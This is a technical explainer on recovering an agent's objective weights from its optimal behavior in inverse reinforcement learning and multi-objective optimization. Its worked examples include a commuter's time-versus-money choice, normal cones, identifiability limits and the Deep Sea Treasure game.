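# Recovering an agent's objective weights from its optimal behavior

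## What weights are, and what it means to recover them

Many decisions involve trade-offs between aims. A driver, for example, wants to arrive soon, keep a safe distance and stay clear of the curb. A common model of such an agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, treats each aim as an objective, a quantity on which the agent can score higher or lower. Each objective has a number attached to it, called its weight. The model assumes that the agent maximizes the sum of the objectives, each multiplied by its weight. Someone who knows the weights can work out the best behavior. In the inverse problem, an observer sees only the best behavior and wants to find the weights.

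Weights can be hard to write down even for people who act on them every day. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the example of highway driving. They could both drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function (the rule that assigns a number to each situation) for "driving well". Showing a learner how to drive is easier. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior that the observer assumes is optimal or nearly so. Operations researchers study the wider question as inverse optimization. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Dong (2026) says the central obstacle is that many scoring rules can explain the same behavior.

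### A journey with two objectives

The standard model of a decision that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of a set of states, picks an action, and collects a reward. The current state and the action fix the probability of each possible next state. The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment. The reward is specified separately, and the weights are part of it. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Most versions also discount rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the total over an endless run stays finite.

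Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the version with several objectives, where the reward is a list with one number per objective. The vector return of a policy, written J, is the sum of the discounted lists along a run, averaged over the runs that chance could produce.

One of their examples is a journey across a city. In this version, which uses invented figures, a commuter cares about time and money. The states are home, the platform, the open road, a traffic jam and the office. The transition probabilities include a one-in-three chance of a jam, so a taxi takes 12 minutes without a jam and 21 with one, or 15 on average. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting.

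| Policy | Expected minutes | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 15 | 23 |
| Shared ride | 30 | 15 |
| Subway | 40 | 3 |
| Bus | 50 | 4 |

The commuter wants to spend fewer minutes and fewer dollars, so both enter the vector return with a minus sign, as in J(taxi) = (−15, −23). The bus is slower and more expensive than the subway, so no sensible commuter takes it. The other three options are Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Their vector returns form the Pareto front.

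Choosing among the three options on the front requires a further rule, such as linear scalarization, which combines the two objectives into one score, w·J = w_time × J_time + w_money × J_money. With the weight vector w = (0.5, 1), the subway scores highest at −23, followed by the bus at −29, the shared ride at −30 and the taxi at −30.5. With w = (1, 1), the taxi scores highest. Hayes and colleagues note that a weighted sum fits well where the objectives are goods with a market price, but that some human preferences do not take this form. Everything below assumes that the agent's preferences can be expressed as a weighted sum.

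No weights make the shared ride the best option. It costs $12 more than the subway and saves 10 minutes, so a commuter who prefers it to the subway must value a minute at $1.20 or more. It costs $8 less than the taxi and takes 15 minutes longer, so preferring it to the taxi means valuing a minute at 53 cents or less. The shared ride is an unsupported point of the Pareto front, while the taxi and the subway are supported points, meaning that each maximizes some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, not all zero.

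The shared ride's place on the front also depends on ruling out random choice. If a commuter picks between two policies by a weighted coin toss, the expected vector return is the weighted average of their two returns, as Abbeel and Ng point out. Taking the taxi two days in five and the subway on the other three averages 30 minutes and $11, which beats the shared ride on both time and cost. Hayes and colleagues therefore make deciding which policies to allow an early step in any analysis. Random choice is not always acceptable, and they give the example of patients, who would probably object to having their medicines selected at random.

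### The consistent set

Suppose that an observer knows the table and sees the commuter take the subway every morning. The observer asks which weight vectors w satisfy

w·J(observed) ≥ w·J(other), for every other policy.

The set of all answers is the consistent set. Comparing the chosen option with the taxi gives the inequality −40 w_time − 3 w_money ≥ −15 w_time − 23 w_money, which simplifies to 20 w_money ≥ 25 w_time, or w_time / w_money ≤ 0.80. This ratio is an exchange rate, the number of dollars that make up for losing one minute. The shared ride only requires the rate to be at most 1.20, and the bus adds no constraint, given that neither weight is negative. Every exchange rate from zero to 80 cents a minute therefore fits. The observer knows the options and the choice perfectly but still obtains a range, because the best choice does not change smoothly with the weights. It stays the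 same while the exchange rate rises from zero to 80 cents, then switches to another option.

Copying the commuter does not require a narrower answer. Abbeel and Ng proved that if a policy's vector return is close to the expert's, the policy scores almost as well as the expert under every weight vector of bounded size, including the true one. A narrower answer is needed to predict behavior in a changed environment. If the taxi fare fell from $23 to $13, a commuter who values a minute at 50 cents would switch to the taxi, while one who values it at 20 cents would stay on the subway.

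In longer tasks the other policies are far too many to list, but a shorter test does the same work. Ng and Russell derived it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for weighted objectives. Take each state in turn. Compare the action that the policy chooses there with each action that it rejects, on the assumption that the agent goes back to the policy from the next step on. If none of these single departures raises the weighted sum, then no other policy raises it either. Each comparison gives one linear inequality,

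w·(J after the chosen action − J after the rejected action) ≥ 0,

and each inequality keeps the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin. The consistent set, which Brown and Niekum call the behavioral equivalence class, is the region that all these half-spaces share. It has the shape of a cone with its tip at zero.

Brown and Niekum work through a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, with an exit in the upper left and four moves available in each cell. The reward has two weights, one for standing on white and one for standing on grey. The five cells other than the exit allow 4^5 = 1,024 policies without random choice, but there are only 5 × 3 = 15 ways to change a given policy's move in a single cell. For the policy they chose, the consistent set is a wedge in the plane of the two weights, and every pair of weights inside it leads to the same moves. Both weights are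 negative, so the agent heads for the exit, and grey is so much worse than white that an agent in the top right corner avoids the grey cell.

### Scale, zero weights and units

Two ambiguities remain however rich the behavior is. The first is scale. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales both sides of each inequality equally, so no choice changes. The weight vectors (0.5, 1), (1, 2) and (50, 100) therefore describe the same commuter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. With d objectives, an observer can recover at most d − 1 independent ratios, so "recovering the weights exactly" can only mean recovering these exchange rates between objectives.

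The other ambiguity is the all-zero weight vector. It turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0, so it makes every behavior optimal and belongs to every consistent set, no matter how much behavior is observed or in how many environments. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with no preferences may do anything, including act exactly as an agent with real preferences would. A method guaranteed to recognize every indifferent agent would therefore have to misjudge some agents that are not indifferent, so they define success only for agents whose reward is not constant.

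For weights, normalization solves both problems. Hayes and colleagues require positive weights that sum to 1, which rules out all-zero weights and leaves (1/3, 2/3) as the only allowed multiple of (0.5, 1). Individual weights can be allowed to be zero without bringing back either problem, and this includes the commuter who ignores money. An upper limit on the size of the weight vector, such as the one Abbeel and Ng impose, is not enough because it still allows all-zero weights.

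Normalized weights depend on the units of measurement, so they shouldn't be read as percentages of importance. If the observer counts money in dimes instead of dollars, every fare becomes ten times as large a number, and the weight on money must fall to a tenth of its old value to keep the scores the same. The trade-off of 50 cents a minute becomes 5 dimes a minute. Changing minutes to hours has a larger effect. The commuter with weights (1/3, 2/3) on minutes and dollars has weights of about (0.97, 0.03) on hours and dollars. The apparent share of time rises from a third to 97 percent, although the commuter still takes the same train.

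Even once the units are fixed, a weight gives the value of one unit of an objective, not how much that objective influences the choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a grid with pools of lava in which each step on lava has a weight of −8 and each step of any kind a weight of −0.05. On these two terms alone, one step on lava lowers the reward as much as 160 steps of delay. Yet an agent that never touches lava loses nothing to the lava weight, while the penalty for each step keeps adding up. A fairer measure of an objective's influence is its weight multiplied by how much the options differ on that objective. For the commuter who values a minute at 50 cents, the 25-minute difference between taxi and subway is worth $12.50 and the fares differ by $20, so the fare determines the choice. The comparison gives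 the same result in any units.

### Unknown weights, unknown rewards and missing data

Researchers often say that rewards "cannot be identified" from behavior. The phrase can refer to several different problems, and a result about one may not hold for another.

In the commuter example, the observer knows the objectives, time and money, but not the ratio of their weights. Assuming that this list is complete is a strong assumption. If the commuter also cared about comfort, the observer would misread a taste for quiet trains as a low value of time, and could not detect the mistake from the inequalities as long as some exchange rate between time and money still satisfied them.

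An observer without a list of objectives has a much harder task, because each state may have its own reward. In Brown and Niekum's grid, this observer must find six rewards instead of two weights, and far more combinations fit the same moves. Some of this ambiguity is systematic. Potential shaping, for instance, adds a term to the reward that leaves all optimal policies unchanged. A proof that this observer cannot find the reward does not show that an observer with the right list cannot find the weights.

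Having too little data is an estimation problem, which more observation solves. Identification concerns what would remain unknown even if the observer knew the whole policy without error. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) makes the same distinction, separating the task of working out the policy from observed actions from that of inferring rewards from a given policy. Its main result is that even when an agent mixes some randomness into its choices, perfect knowledge of the policy does not fully determine the reward. Larian and colleagues prove a counterpart for weights on known features. Unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the weights undetermined if all the paths available there have the same value for some combination of features that matters elsewhere. For example, if every route into a city has the same fixed toll, the weight on the toll could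 be anything, because the choice of route doesn't change the amount paid.

An algorithm can also return a single weight vector when the expert's behavior does not identify one. The standard formulation that Dong sets out seeks small weights under which the expert's action beats each alternative by a fixed margin, with a penalty for falling short. The preference for small weights, rather than the expert's behavior, determines which of the many fitting vectors the algorithm returns.

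Brown and Niekum demonstrated the optimal policy on their six-cell grid with a single walk to the exit. The walk showed that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, but it did not rule out that the two are equal. A walk from the top right corner, where the agent has to avoid the grey cell, would have produced the same wedge as the complete policy, so further demonstrations of that policy in the same grid would add nothing.

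## Choosing one option from a short list

When the commuter took the subway, the observer could put an upper limit on the exchange rate but no lower limit above zero, because the subway is also the cheapest option. A choice from the middle of a list can give both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose that an agent wants high scores on two objectives and chooses Q from three options, P = (10, 2), Q = (8, 6) and R = (3, 9).

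### Two inequalities

By taking Q instead of P, the agent gives up 2 units of the first objective and gains 4 units of the second. If w1 and w2 are the weights, this means

8w1 + 6w2 ≥ 10w1 + 2w2, so w1/w2 ≤ 2.

By taking Q instead of R, it gives up 3 units of the second objective and gains 5 units of the first:

8w1 + 6w2 ≥ 3w1 + 9w2, so w1/w2 ≥ 0.6.

The exchange rate w1/w2, in units of the second objective per unit of the first, is between 0.6 and 2. If the weights sum to 1, the weight on the first objective is between 0.375 and about 0.667. The observer doesn't have to assume that the weights are nonnegative here, because no negative weight satisfies both inequalities.

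The observer cannot narrow this range, because Q is the best option at every rate inside it. An agent with weights (0.7, 1) scores P, Q and R at 9, 11.6 and 11.1. An agent with weights (1.9, 1) scores them at 21, 21.2 and 14.7. Both choose Q, although the second agent values the first objective almost three times as highly as the first agent does.

A longer list can narrow the range. Suppose the agent could also have taken S = (9, 4.5) and still took Q. It turned down one more unit of the first objective to keep 1.5 units of the second, so w1/w2 ≤ 1.5. The range shrinks to 0.6–1.5. The lower limit stays the same because it comes from the comparison with R. The table shows how the four options divide the possible exchange rates.

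| Option | Scores | Best at these rates, without S | Best at these rates, with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 2) | 2 or more | 2.5 or more |
| S | (9, 4.5) | – | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Q | (8, 6) | 0.6 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| R | (3, 9) | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |

Not every rejected option narrows the range. If S had scored (9, 3.5) instead, the new inequality would have been w1/w2 ≤ 2.5, which the observer already knew. The point (9, 3.5) lies below the straight line from P to Q, so it is unsupported, like the shared ride. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves the general rule that an observer can find all the weights that fit a choice by comparing it only with the corners of the set of attainable scores. These corners are the Pareto-optimal points that are not mixtures of other attainable points. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2020) uses the same fact to shorten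 the list of inequalities. Each comparison limits the weights to a half-space, and the observer can drop any option whose half-space already contains all the weights that the other comparisons allow.

### The normal cone

The same result can be shown on a plot with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Each option is a point, and the weight vector is an arrow. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a line at right angles to the arrow. If this line slides in the direction of the arrow, the last option it touches is the agent's best choice.

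Turning the arrow tilts the line. When the arrow points along (2, 1), the line lies flat against the edge from P to Q and touches both. When it points along (3, 5), the line lies flat against the edge from Q to R. In every direction between these two, it touches Q alone. The consistent set is therefore a wedge with one side at right angles to each of the two edges that meet at Q. Mathematicians call it the normal cone at Q, the set of all directions in which no attainable point lies farther out than Q:

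N(Q) = {w : w·(Q − y) ≥ 0 for every attainable y}.

The more sharply the boundary turns at the chosen point, the wider the cone. At Q, the turn and the cone are both about 32 degrees. Adding S blunts the corner and narrows the cone to 25 degrees. *CaVE* (2023) describes the same cone for linear programs, in which a planner minimizes a total cost under linear constraints. Two cost vectors lead to the same optimal solution if and only if they lie in the same cone.

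The same geometry applies to agents that act over time. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If there are finitely many states and actions, the possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. The rewards that make a policy optimal form the normal cone at its point on this polytope, restricted by a normalization that fixes the scale. The possible vector returns also form a polytope, because the vector return is a weighted sum of the frequencies. Hayes and colleagues note that in such environments some finite set of policies includes a best one for every weight vector, even if the agent may choose at random. A finite environment is therefore equivalent to a longer list of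 options, and an observer should normally expect to recover a range of weights.

### Ties

The list can give an exact answer if the agent may mix options, for instance by tossing a coin between P and Q, which gives the expected scores (9, 4). The weighted sum of a mixture is the average of the weighted sums of its parts, so this mixture can be best only if P and Q are both best. P is best at rates of 2 or more and Q at rates from 0.6 to 2, so the rate must be 2 if the agent chooses the mixture. Bachtler's general version is that a mixture is best for exactly those weights at which all its parts are best.

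The proportions of the mixture give no further information about the weights. An agent that takes P nine times in ten averages (9.8, 2.4), and one that takes Q nine times in ten averages (8.2, 5.6). Both have an exchange rate of exactly 2, so the first agent does not care more about the first objective than the second agent does. At that rate P, Q and all their mixtures score the same, so something outside the weighted sum, such as habit, must determine the proportions.

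Such ties are rare. In *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove that for almost every vector of positive weights, all the best options have the same score on every objective. With two objectives, the exceptions are at most countably many exchange rates. The theorem holds for any set of options, including infinite sets and sets with gaps. In the list P, Q, R the only exceptions are 0.6 and 2, so an agent whose rate comes from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being indifferent between two best options. The theorem shows that the weights almost always determine the best options' scores, but it does not imply that those scores determine the weights. At a rate of 1, for example, Q is the only best option, but an observer who sees the agent choose Q cannot tell whether the rate is 1 or 0.7.

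Because exact ties are rare, an observer who sees a mixture should first check that it comes from a single agent. If half of a population takes P and the other half takes R, the average is (6.5, 5.5), which is worse than Q on both objectives. This average is optimal among all mixtures only if the two weights are equal and negative, such as (−1, −1). An observer who treated the average as one agent's choice would conclude that people want as little as possible of both objectives, when they all want more.

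*Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example of the same error. Its decision makers want to keep two quantities low and can choose any point in a triangle. The observed choices are spread evenly over parts of two sides. Only weights in the ratio 6 to 1 fit the choices on one side, and only weights in the ratio 1 to 6 fit those on the other. The average of all the choices lies inside the triangle, where only all-zero weights fit. If the observer rules out zero weights by normalizing, as *Inverse Optimization* (2015) does in its standard formulation, no weights fit. Moving the average to the nearest point on the boundary gives the weights (−1, −1), the opposite of what the decision makers want.

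### Smooth fronts

One choice from a list fits many weights because there are gaps between the options. Suppose instead that the agent can choose any point on the quarter circle f1² + f2² = 1, where f1 and f2 are its nonnegative scores on the two objectives, and it chooses (0.6, 0.8). Near this point, a small gain in the first objective lowers the second by 0.75 times as much. If the agent's exchange rate were above 0.75, it would do better by moving a little to the right along the curve, and if the rate were below 0.75, by moving a little to the left. The rate is therefore exactly 0.75, and the weights are in the ratio 3:4.

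The argument from the three-option list also applies to the full arc, where the chosen point has neighbors arbitrarily close to it. If the agent could choose only among points 10 degrees apart on the arc, its choice of (0.6, 0.8) would show that the ratio of the first weight to the second is between 0.62 and 0.90. With points one degree apart, the range would be 0.74 to 0.76. On the full arc, the range narrows to the single value 0.75.

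The same calculation works at every point (a, b) between the ends of the arc. The weights there are in the ratio a:b, so each point has a different weight vector. At the end point (1, 0), the only nonnegative weights that fit are multiples of (1, 0), so an agent that chooses it gives no weight to the second objective. The front has to be curved as well as smooth for different points to have different weights. On a straight front, like the edge from P to Q, the exchange rate is exact but the same at every point.

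Constraints can bring back ranges even when the objectives themselves are smooth. In an example by Dong and Zeng, an agent chooses two nonnegative amounts, x1 and x2, within fixed limits, and wants to keep two costs low:

cost 1 = x1² + 2x2² + 6x1 + 2x2

cost 2 = 2x1² + x2² − 12x1 − 10x2

Let v be the weight on the first cost and 1 − v the weight on the second. The best x1 is (6 − 9v)/(2 − v) until it reaches zero at v = 2/3. For v between 2/9 and 5/6, the best x2 is (5 − 6v)/(1 + v), which reaches zero at v = 5/6. If the agent chooses x1 = 1 and x2 = 4/3, an observer can solve for v and get 1/2. If the agent chooses zero for both, the observer learns only that v is at least 5/6, meaning the first cost counts at least five times as much as the second. With v above 5/6, the agent would choose negative amounts if the constraints allowed it, so every v in that range leads to the same choice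 of zero for both.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a similar effect for agents that act over time. Inequality constraints that hold with equality at the chosen behavior can add directions to the normal cone, in which case more rewards are consistent with that behavior.

Dong and Zeng call a problem bijective if, roughly, different weights always lead to different choices. They prove that the weights their method estimates converge to the true ones as the data grow, provided that the problem is bijective, the data contain no noise, and some further conditions hold. Their example with the two costs is not bijective, since every v from 5/6 to 1 leads to the same choice.

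### When some weights must exist

So far the observer could always find weights for the agent's choice. A classical theorem guarantees this for every Pareto-optimal point if the problem is convex, meaning that for any two options and any weighted average of their scores, some available option does at least as well as that average on every objective. Every Pareto-optimal point then maximizes some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, not all zero. This follows from the supporting-hyperplane theorem of convex geometry. The quarter circle is convex in this sense, but the list P, Q, R is not, unless the agent may mix options. Dong and Zeng state the theorem for convex costs on a convex set. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states it under the weaker condition used here, written for costs, and extends it to points that are only weakly Pareto-optimal,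 meaning that no option beats them on all objectives at once.

The proof uses the region of all points that are better than the chosen point on every objective. This region contains no attainable point, because otherwise the agent's choice would not be Pareto-optimal. The region is convex, and so is the set of attainable points once we add every point that is worse than some attainable point. A flat boundary always separates two convex sets that do not overlap. It is a line for two objectives, a plane for three and a hyperplane in general. Let w be the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the better region. With w as the weights, no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than the chosen one. None of the weights can be negative, because the better region extends without limit along every objective, so a negative weight would put part of it on the wrong side of the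 boundary.

The theorem guarantees that some weights exist, but they are unique up to scale only if a single hyperplane touches the attainable set at the chosen point. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) describes the two-objective case, where the weight vector sets the slope of a line that touches the set at a tangent point. Each point on the quarter circle has one tangent, but at Q the line can tilt through 32 degrees and still touch the set there. An observed point therefore determines the weights up to scale only if it has a single tangent, and *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) goes too far in saying that one observed point on the Pareto front lets an analyst recover "the weight vector that generated the solution".

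### More than two objectives

With k objectives there are k − 1 independent exchange rates, and each tie between best options gives one equation relating them. One example has three objectives and the options A = (6, 0, 0), B = (0, 3, 0) and C = (0, 0, 2).

| Behavior | Weights that fit |
|---|---|
| Takes A | w2 ≤ 2w1 and w3 ≤ 3w1 |
| Mixes A and B | w2 = 2w1 and w3 ≤ 3w1 |
| Mixes A, B and C | multiples of (1, 2, 3) |

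An agent that mixes A and B reveals one exchange rate exactly and only a range for the other. Fixing both takes two independent ties, and in general exact recovery takes k − 1 independent ties. If the list included D = (3, 1.5, 0), which lies halfway between A and B, an agent indifferent between A and B would be indifferent among all three, so the observer would learn nothing more about w3 from the extra tie.

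Without any ties, the observer is in the same position as someone who sees the agent take A. Bachtler proves that when the attainable set has finitely many corners, the normalized weights that fit a choice fill a (k − 1)-dimensional region if and only if the choice is a corner. A smooth, curved surface, by contrast, provides all k − 1 ties at once, because a tiny step in any of the tangent plane's k − 1 independent directions barely changes the weighted sum. On the sphere f1² + f2² + f3² = 1, an agent that chooses (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) must have weights in the ratio 2:2:1.

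### Objectives that do not vary or that move together

Some weights cannot be recovered for a different reason. Every inequality compares the chosen option with another one, so only the differences between their scores matter. If P, Q and R all score 5 on a third objective, its weight cancels out. When the weights must sum to 1, this also leaves the sizes of the other two uncertain, since (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) both fit the choice of Q. The ratio of the first two weights still lies between 0.6 and 2.

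Two objectives that always move together cause a similar problem. Let the third objective always be twice the first, so that P, Q and R score 20, 16 and 6 on it. The weighted sum becomes

w1 f1 + w2 f2 + w3 (2f1) = (w1 + 2w3) f1 + w2 f2.

The observer can tell that (w1 + 2w3)/w2 lies between 0.6 and 2, but not how the combined weight w1 + 2w3 is divided between the first and third objectives. For example, each option scores the same under the weights (1, 1, 0) as under (0, 1, 0.5). The same problem arises when observing a haulage company whose trucks all burn the same fuel. If the company accepts slower deliveries to burn less fuel, it may be trying to save money, cut emissions or both. The distinction would matter if a cleaner but more expensive fuel became available.

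If the two objectives move in exactly opposite directions, the observer can infer only the difference between their weights, after adjusting for units, so an agent that cares strongly about both can look like one that cares about neither.

When the objectives always add up to the same total, adding a constant to every weight does not change which option is best. Suppose someone chooses among daily schedules that divide 24 hours between work, sleep and leisure, and the three objectives are the hours spent on each. Adding 10 to every weight adds 240 to every schedule's score, so the weights (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) lead to the same choices from any list of schedules. But an hour of leisure is worth three hours of work under the first weights and about 1.2 under the second. The observer therefore cannot recover even the exchange rates between objectives, only how the differences between the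 weights compare with one another.

In each case, some combination u·f of the objectives has the same value for every option, which is the condition Larian and colleagues identified. Adding any multiple of u to the weights therefore doesn't change the agent's choice. The vector u is (0, 0, 1) when the third objective is constant, (2, 0, −1) when the third is twice the first, and (1, 1, 1) for the 24-hour day.

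The visit frequencies that Kim and colleagues use also have a fixed total (they sum to 1), so a reward that is the same for every state and action makes all behavior optimal, just as all-zero weights do. Their normalization requires nonnegative rewards that sum to 1, which still allows this constant reward. They point out that an algorithm that only looks for a reward satisfying the constraints may return the constant one, and they add further conditions to avoid it.

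## Deep Sea Treasure, where no weights explain most of the best tradeoffs

In a convex problem, every Pareto-optimal choice is optimal for some set of weights, but without convexity, a Pareto-optimal choice may not be optimal for any weights, like the commuter's shared ride. Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that researchers use to test learning algorithms with several objectives, has ten Pareto-optimal results, and a weighted sum can explain only two of them.

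### The task

The agent controls a submarine that starts in the top left corner of a grid ten squares wide and eleven squares deep. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, with the more valuable ones farther from the start, and the run ends when the submarine reaches one of them. The agent has two objectives, which are to collect as much treasure as possible and to take as few steps as possible. Every step scores −1 on time, and only the last step scores on treasure.

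*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) credits the game to Peter Vamplew and co-workers and describes its rules. The game has no randomness. The submarine can reach 60 of the squares, and if it runs into the seabed, it stays where it is and uses up a step. The original version ends a run after 1,000 steps.

The treasures are usually worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The smallest lies one step below the start and the largest is 19 steps away. Some versions use different values. Cassimon and colleagues mention one set that other researchers chose to make the front convex, and another for a variant named Bountiful Sea Treasure.

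The fastest route to each of the ten treasures is Pareto-optimal, because each larger treasure takes more steps to reach. Taking a slower route to the same treasure has no benefit. Cassimon and colleagues prove that a run with a collision is worse than the same run without it, and that a run that times out is worse than one that finds a treasure.

### Two treasures with weights and eight without

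Let r be the exchange rate w_time / w_treasure, the number of units of treasure that make up for one extra step. A route that reaches treasure T in s steps then scores T − r × s, in units of treasure. The nearest treasure scores 1 − r and the farthest scores 124 − 19r. The two scores are equal when r = 123/18, or about 6.83 units of treasure per step. The agent takes treasure 1 above this rate and treasure 124 below it.

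No rate makes any other treasure the best choice. For example, an agent that takes 50 instead of 1 spends 13 more steps to gain 49 units, so its rate can be at most 49/13, or 3.77. It also gives up 74 units to save 5 steps by taking 50 instead of 124, so its rate must be at least 74/5, or 14.8. No rate satisfies both conditions. The table gives the two limits for every treasure.

| Treasure | Steps | At least as good as treasure 1 if r is | At least as good as treasure 124 if r is |
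|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 6.83 or more |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 or less | 7.63 or more |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 or less | 8.64 or more |
| 5 | 7 | 0.67 or less | 9.92 or more |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 or less | 10.55 or more |
| 16 | 9 | 1.88 or less | 10.80 or more |
| 24 | 13 | 1.92 or less | 16.67 or more |
| 50 | 14 | 3.77 or less | 14.80 or more |
| 74 | 17 | 4.56 or less | 25.00 or more |
| 124 | 19 | 6.83 or less | – |

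On a plot of treasure against steps, the eight middle treasures all lie below the straight line that joins the two ends. At 14 steps, for example, the line is at 89.8 units, but the treasure is worth only 50. Comparing a point only with its neighbors can hide this. Treasure 50 looks like a corner of the front because it lies above the short line from 24 to 74, which is at 36.5 at 14 steps. Cassimon and colleagues describe three of the ten points as forming local concavities, but all eight middle points are unsupported.

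Here too, a sharper corner would fit a wider range of weights. If the treasure at 14 steps held 90 units, just above the line, it would be the best choice at rates from 6.80 to 6.85. If it held 100 units, the range would be 4.8 to 7.6.

With the usual treasure values, every agent that maximizes a weighted sum takes either the treasure worth 124 or the one worth 1, unless its rate is exactly at the break-even point of 6.83. If it takes 124, an observer learns that its rate is between zero and 6.83. That range includes an agent that doesn't care about time and one that would give up 6 units of treasure to save a step. If it takes 1, the observer learns only that its rate is at least 6.83.

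If the agent takes one of the eight middle treasures, no weights are consistent with its choice except all zeros, which fit any behavior. The observer therefore learns that an assumption is wrong, whereas in the earlier cases too many weight vectors fit. The agent may have a third objective, may not know about the deeper treasures, or may have made a mistake. It may also want both treasure and speed but combine them by another rule, such as a limit on the number of steps. Seeing it take treasure 50 a thousand times would make a mistake a less likely explanation, but there would still be no nonzero weights that fit.

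An observer who allows negative weights can also go wrong by comparing only the ten fastest routes. With weights of −1 per unit of treasure and +5 per step, the route to the 24-unit treasure is the best of the ten, so the observer could conclude that the agent dislikes treasure and likes delay. Including the slower routes rules out these weights, because an agent with them would keep moving until the time limit.

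### What fitting software reports

Software that estimates weights usually returns an answer even when no weights fit. It searches for the weights that minimize a loss, a measure of how badly a weight vector fits the behavior. One natural loss is the largest shortfall, which is how much lower the agent's choice scores than the best alternative.

Suppose the agent took treasure 50. At the break-even rate, 50 scores about 39.8 less than either 1 or 124. At a lower rate it falls further behind 124, and at a higher rate it falls further behind 1. The loss is therefore smallest at the break-even rate, so the program returns that rate, 6.83.

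The same argument applies to every middle treasure, so the program returns 6.83 whether the agent took 2 or 74. The answer depends only on the two treasures that the agent did not take. The agent's choice affects only the remaining loss, which ranges from 12.7 units for treasure 2 to 59 units for treasure 24.

Other losses can give different answers. A program could add up the shortfalls against whichever of the nine alternatives score higher than the agent's choice. Or it could ignore the scores and look for weights whose predicted result is closest to the observed one. For an agent that took treasure 50, these methods give the following rates.

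| Loss | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Largest shortfall | 6.83 |
| Sum of shortfalls, with the treasure weight fixed at 1 | 3.77 |
| Sum of shortfalls, with weights that sum to 1 | 4.36 |
| Distance to the predicted result, in units of treasure and steps | any rate above 6.83 |
| Distance to the predicted result, with each objective divided by its range | any rate below 6.83 |

Normalization matters here because, when no weights fit perfectly, rescaling them changes how much each shortfall counts. It moves the minimum loss from 3.77 to 4.36, whereas a perfect fit would keep a loss of zero. In the last two rows, a change of units reverses the conclusion. In raw units, 50 in 14 steps is closer to treasure 1 than to treasure 124, because the gaps are 49 and 74 units. After the program divides each objective by its range, the 13-step gap to treasure 1 counts for more, and treasure 124 is closer.

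None of these rates predicts the agent's behavior. At 3.77 and 4.36, the best choice is 124. At 6.83, the smallest and largest treasures tie, and both beat 50. An observer should therefore check the remaining loss before interpreting the weights, because a loss well above zero in a game without noise means that the weights reflect the loss function rather than the agent.

### Letting the agent randomize

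So far the agent had to choose one route. Suppose it can now choose at random, going for treasure 124 with probability 49/123, or about 0.40, and treasure 1 otherwise. It then collects 50 units on average in an average of 1 + 18 × 0.40 steps, or about 8.2. This is much better than collecting 50 units in 14 steps.

For each of the other middle treasures, some mixture of the two ends beats it in the same way. If the agent can randomize, the Pareto front is the straight line between the two ends, and the eight middle treasures are no longer on it. Every point on this line maximizes a weighted sum. An observer who sees the agent randomize between the two ends can recover the exact rate, 6.83, as with the coin toss between P and Q.

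No weights explain an agent that always takes treasure 50, even when randomizing is allowed. If the agent could have randomized and cares only about averages, its choice was inefficient. But if it couldn't randomize, it may have made a good choice that isn't optimal under any weighted sum of the objectives.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this property is general. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, runs that never end and a discount factor below 1. The agent's policy may be random but must be stationary, meaning its action probabilities depend only on the current state. For any fixed starting state or distribution of starting states, the attainable vector returns form a convex set, so each Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weights. A game that ends, like Deep Sea Treasure, also meets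 these conditions if we treat the submarine as staying in a final state without further rewards.

Lu and colleagues say that researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade. Convexity is obvious if the agent can toss a coin before the run to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. But a stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, not on an earlier toss. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not generally average their returns either, because the policies visit different states.

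The agent can nevertheless reproduce the effect of the coin toss. Suppose the mixture reaches treasure 1 in half of its runs and treasures 2 and 124 in a quarter each. In the starting square, the agent goes down with probability 1/2 and right otherwise. In the next square, it must go down toward treasure 2 with probability 1/2, not 1/4, because only half of the runs get that far. In general, the agent takes each action in the same proportion of visits to a state as the mixture does. This policy has the same visit frequencies as the mixture, and therefore the same vector return.

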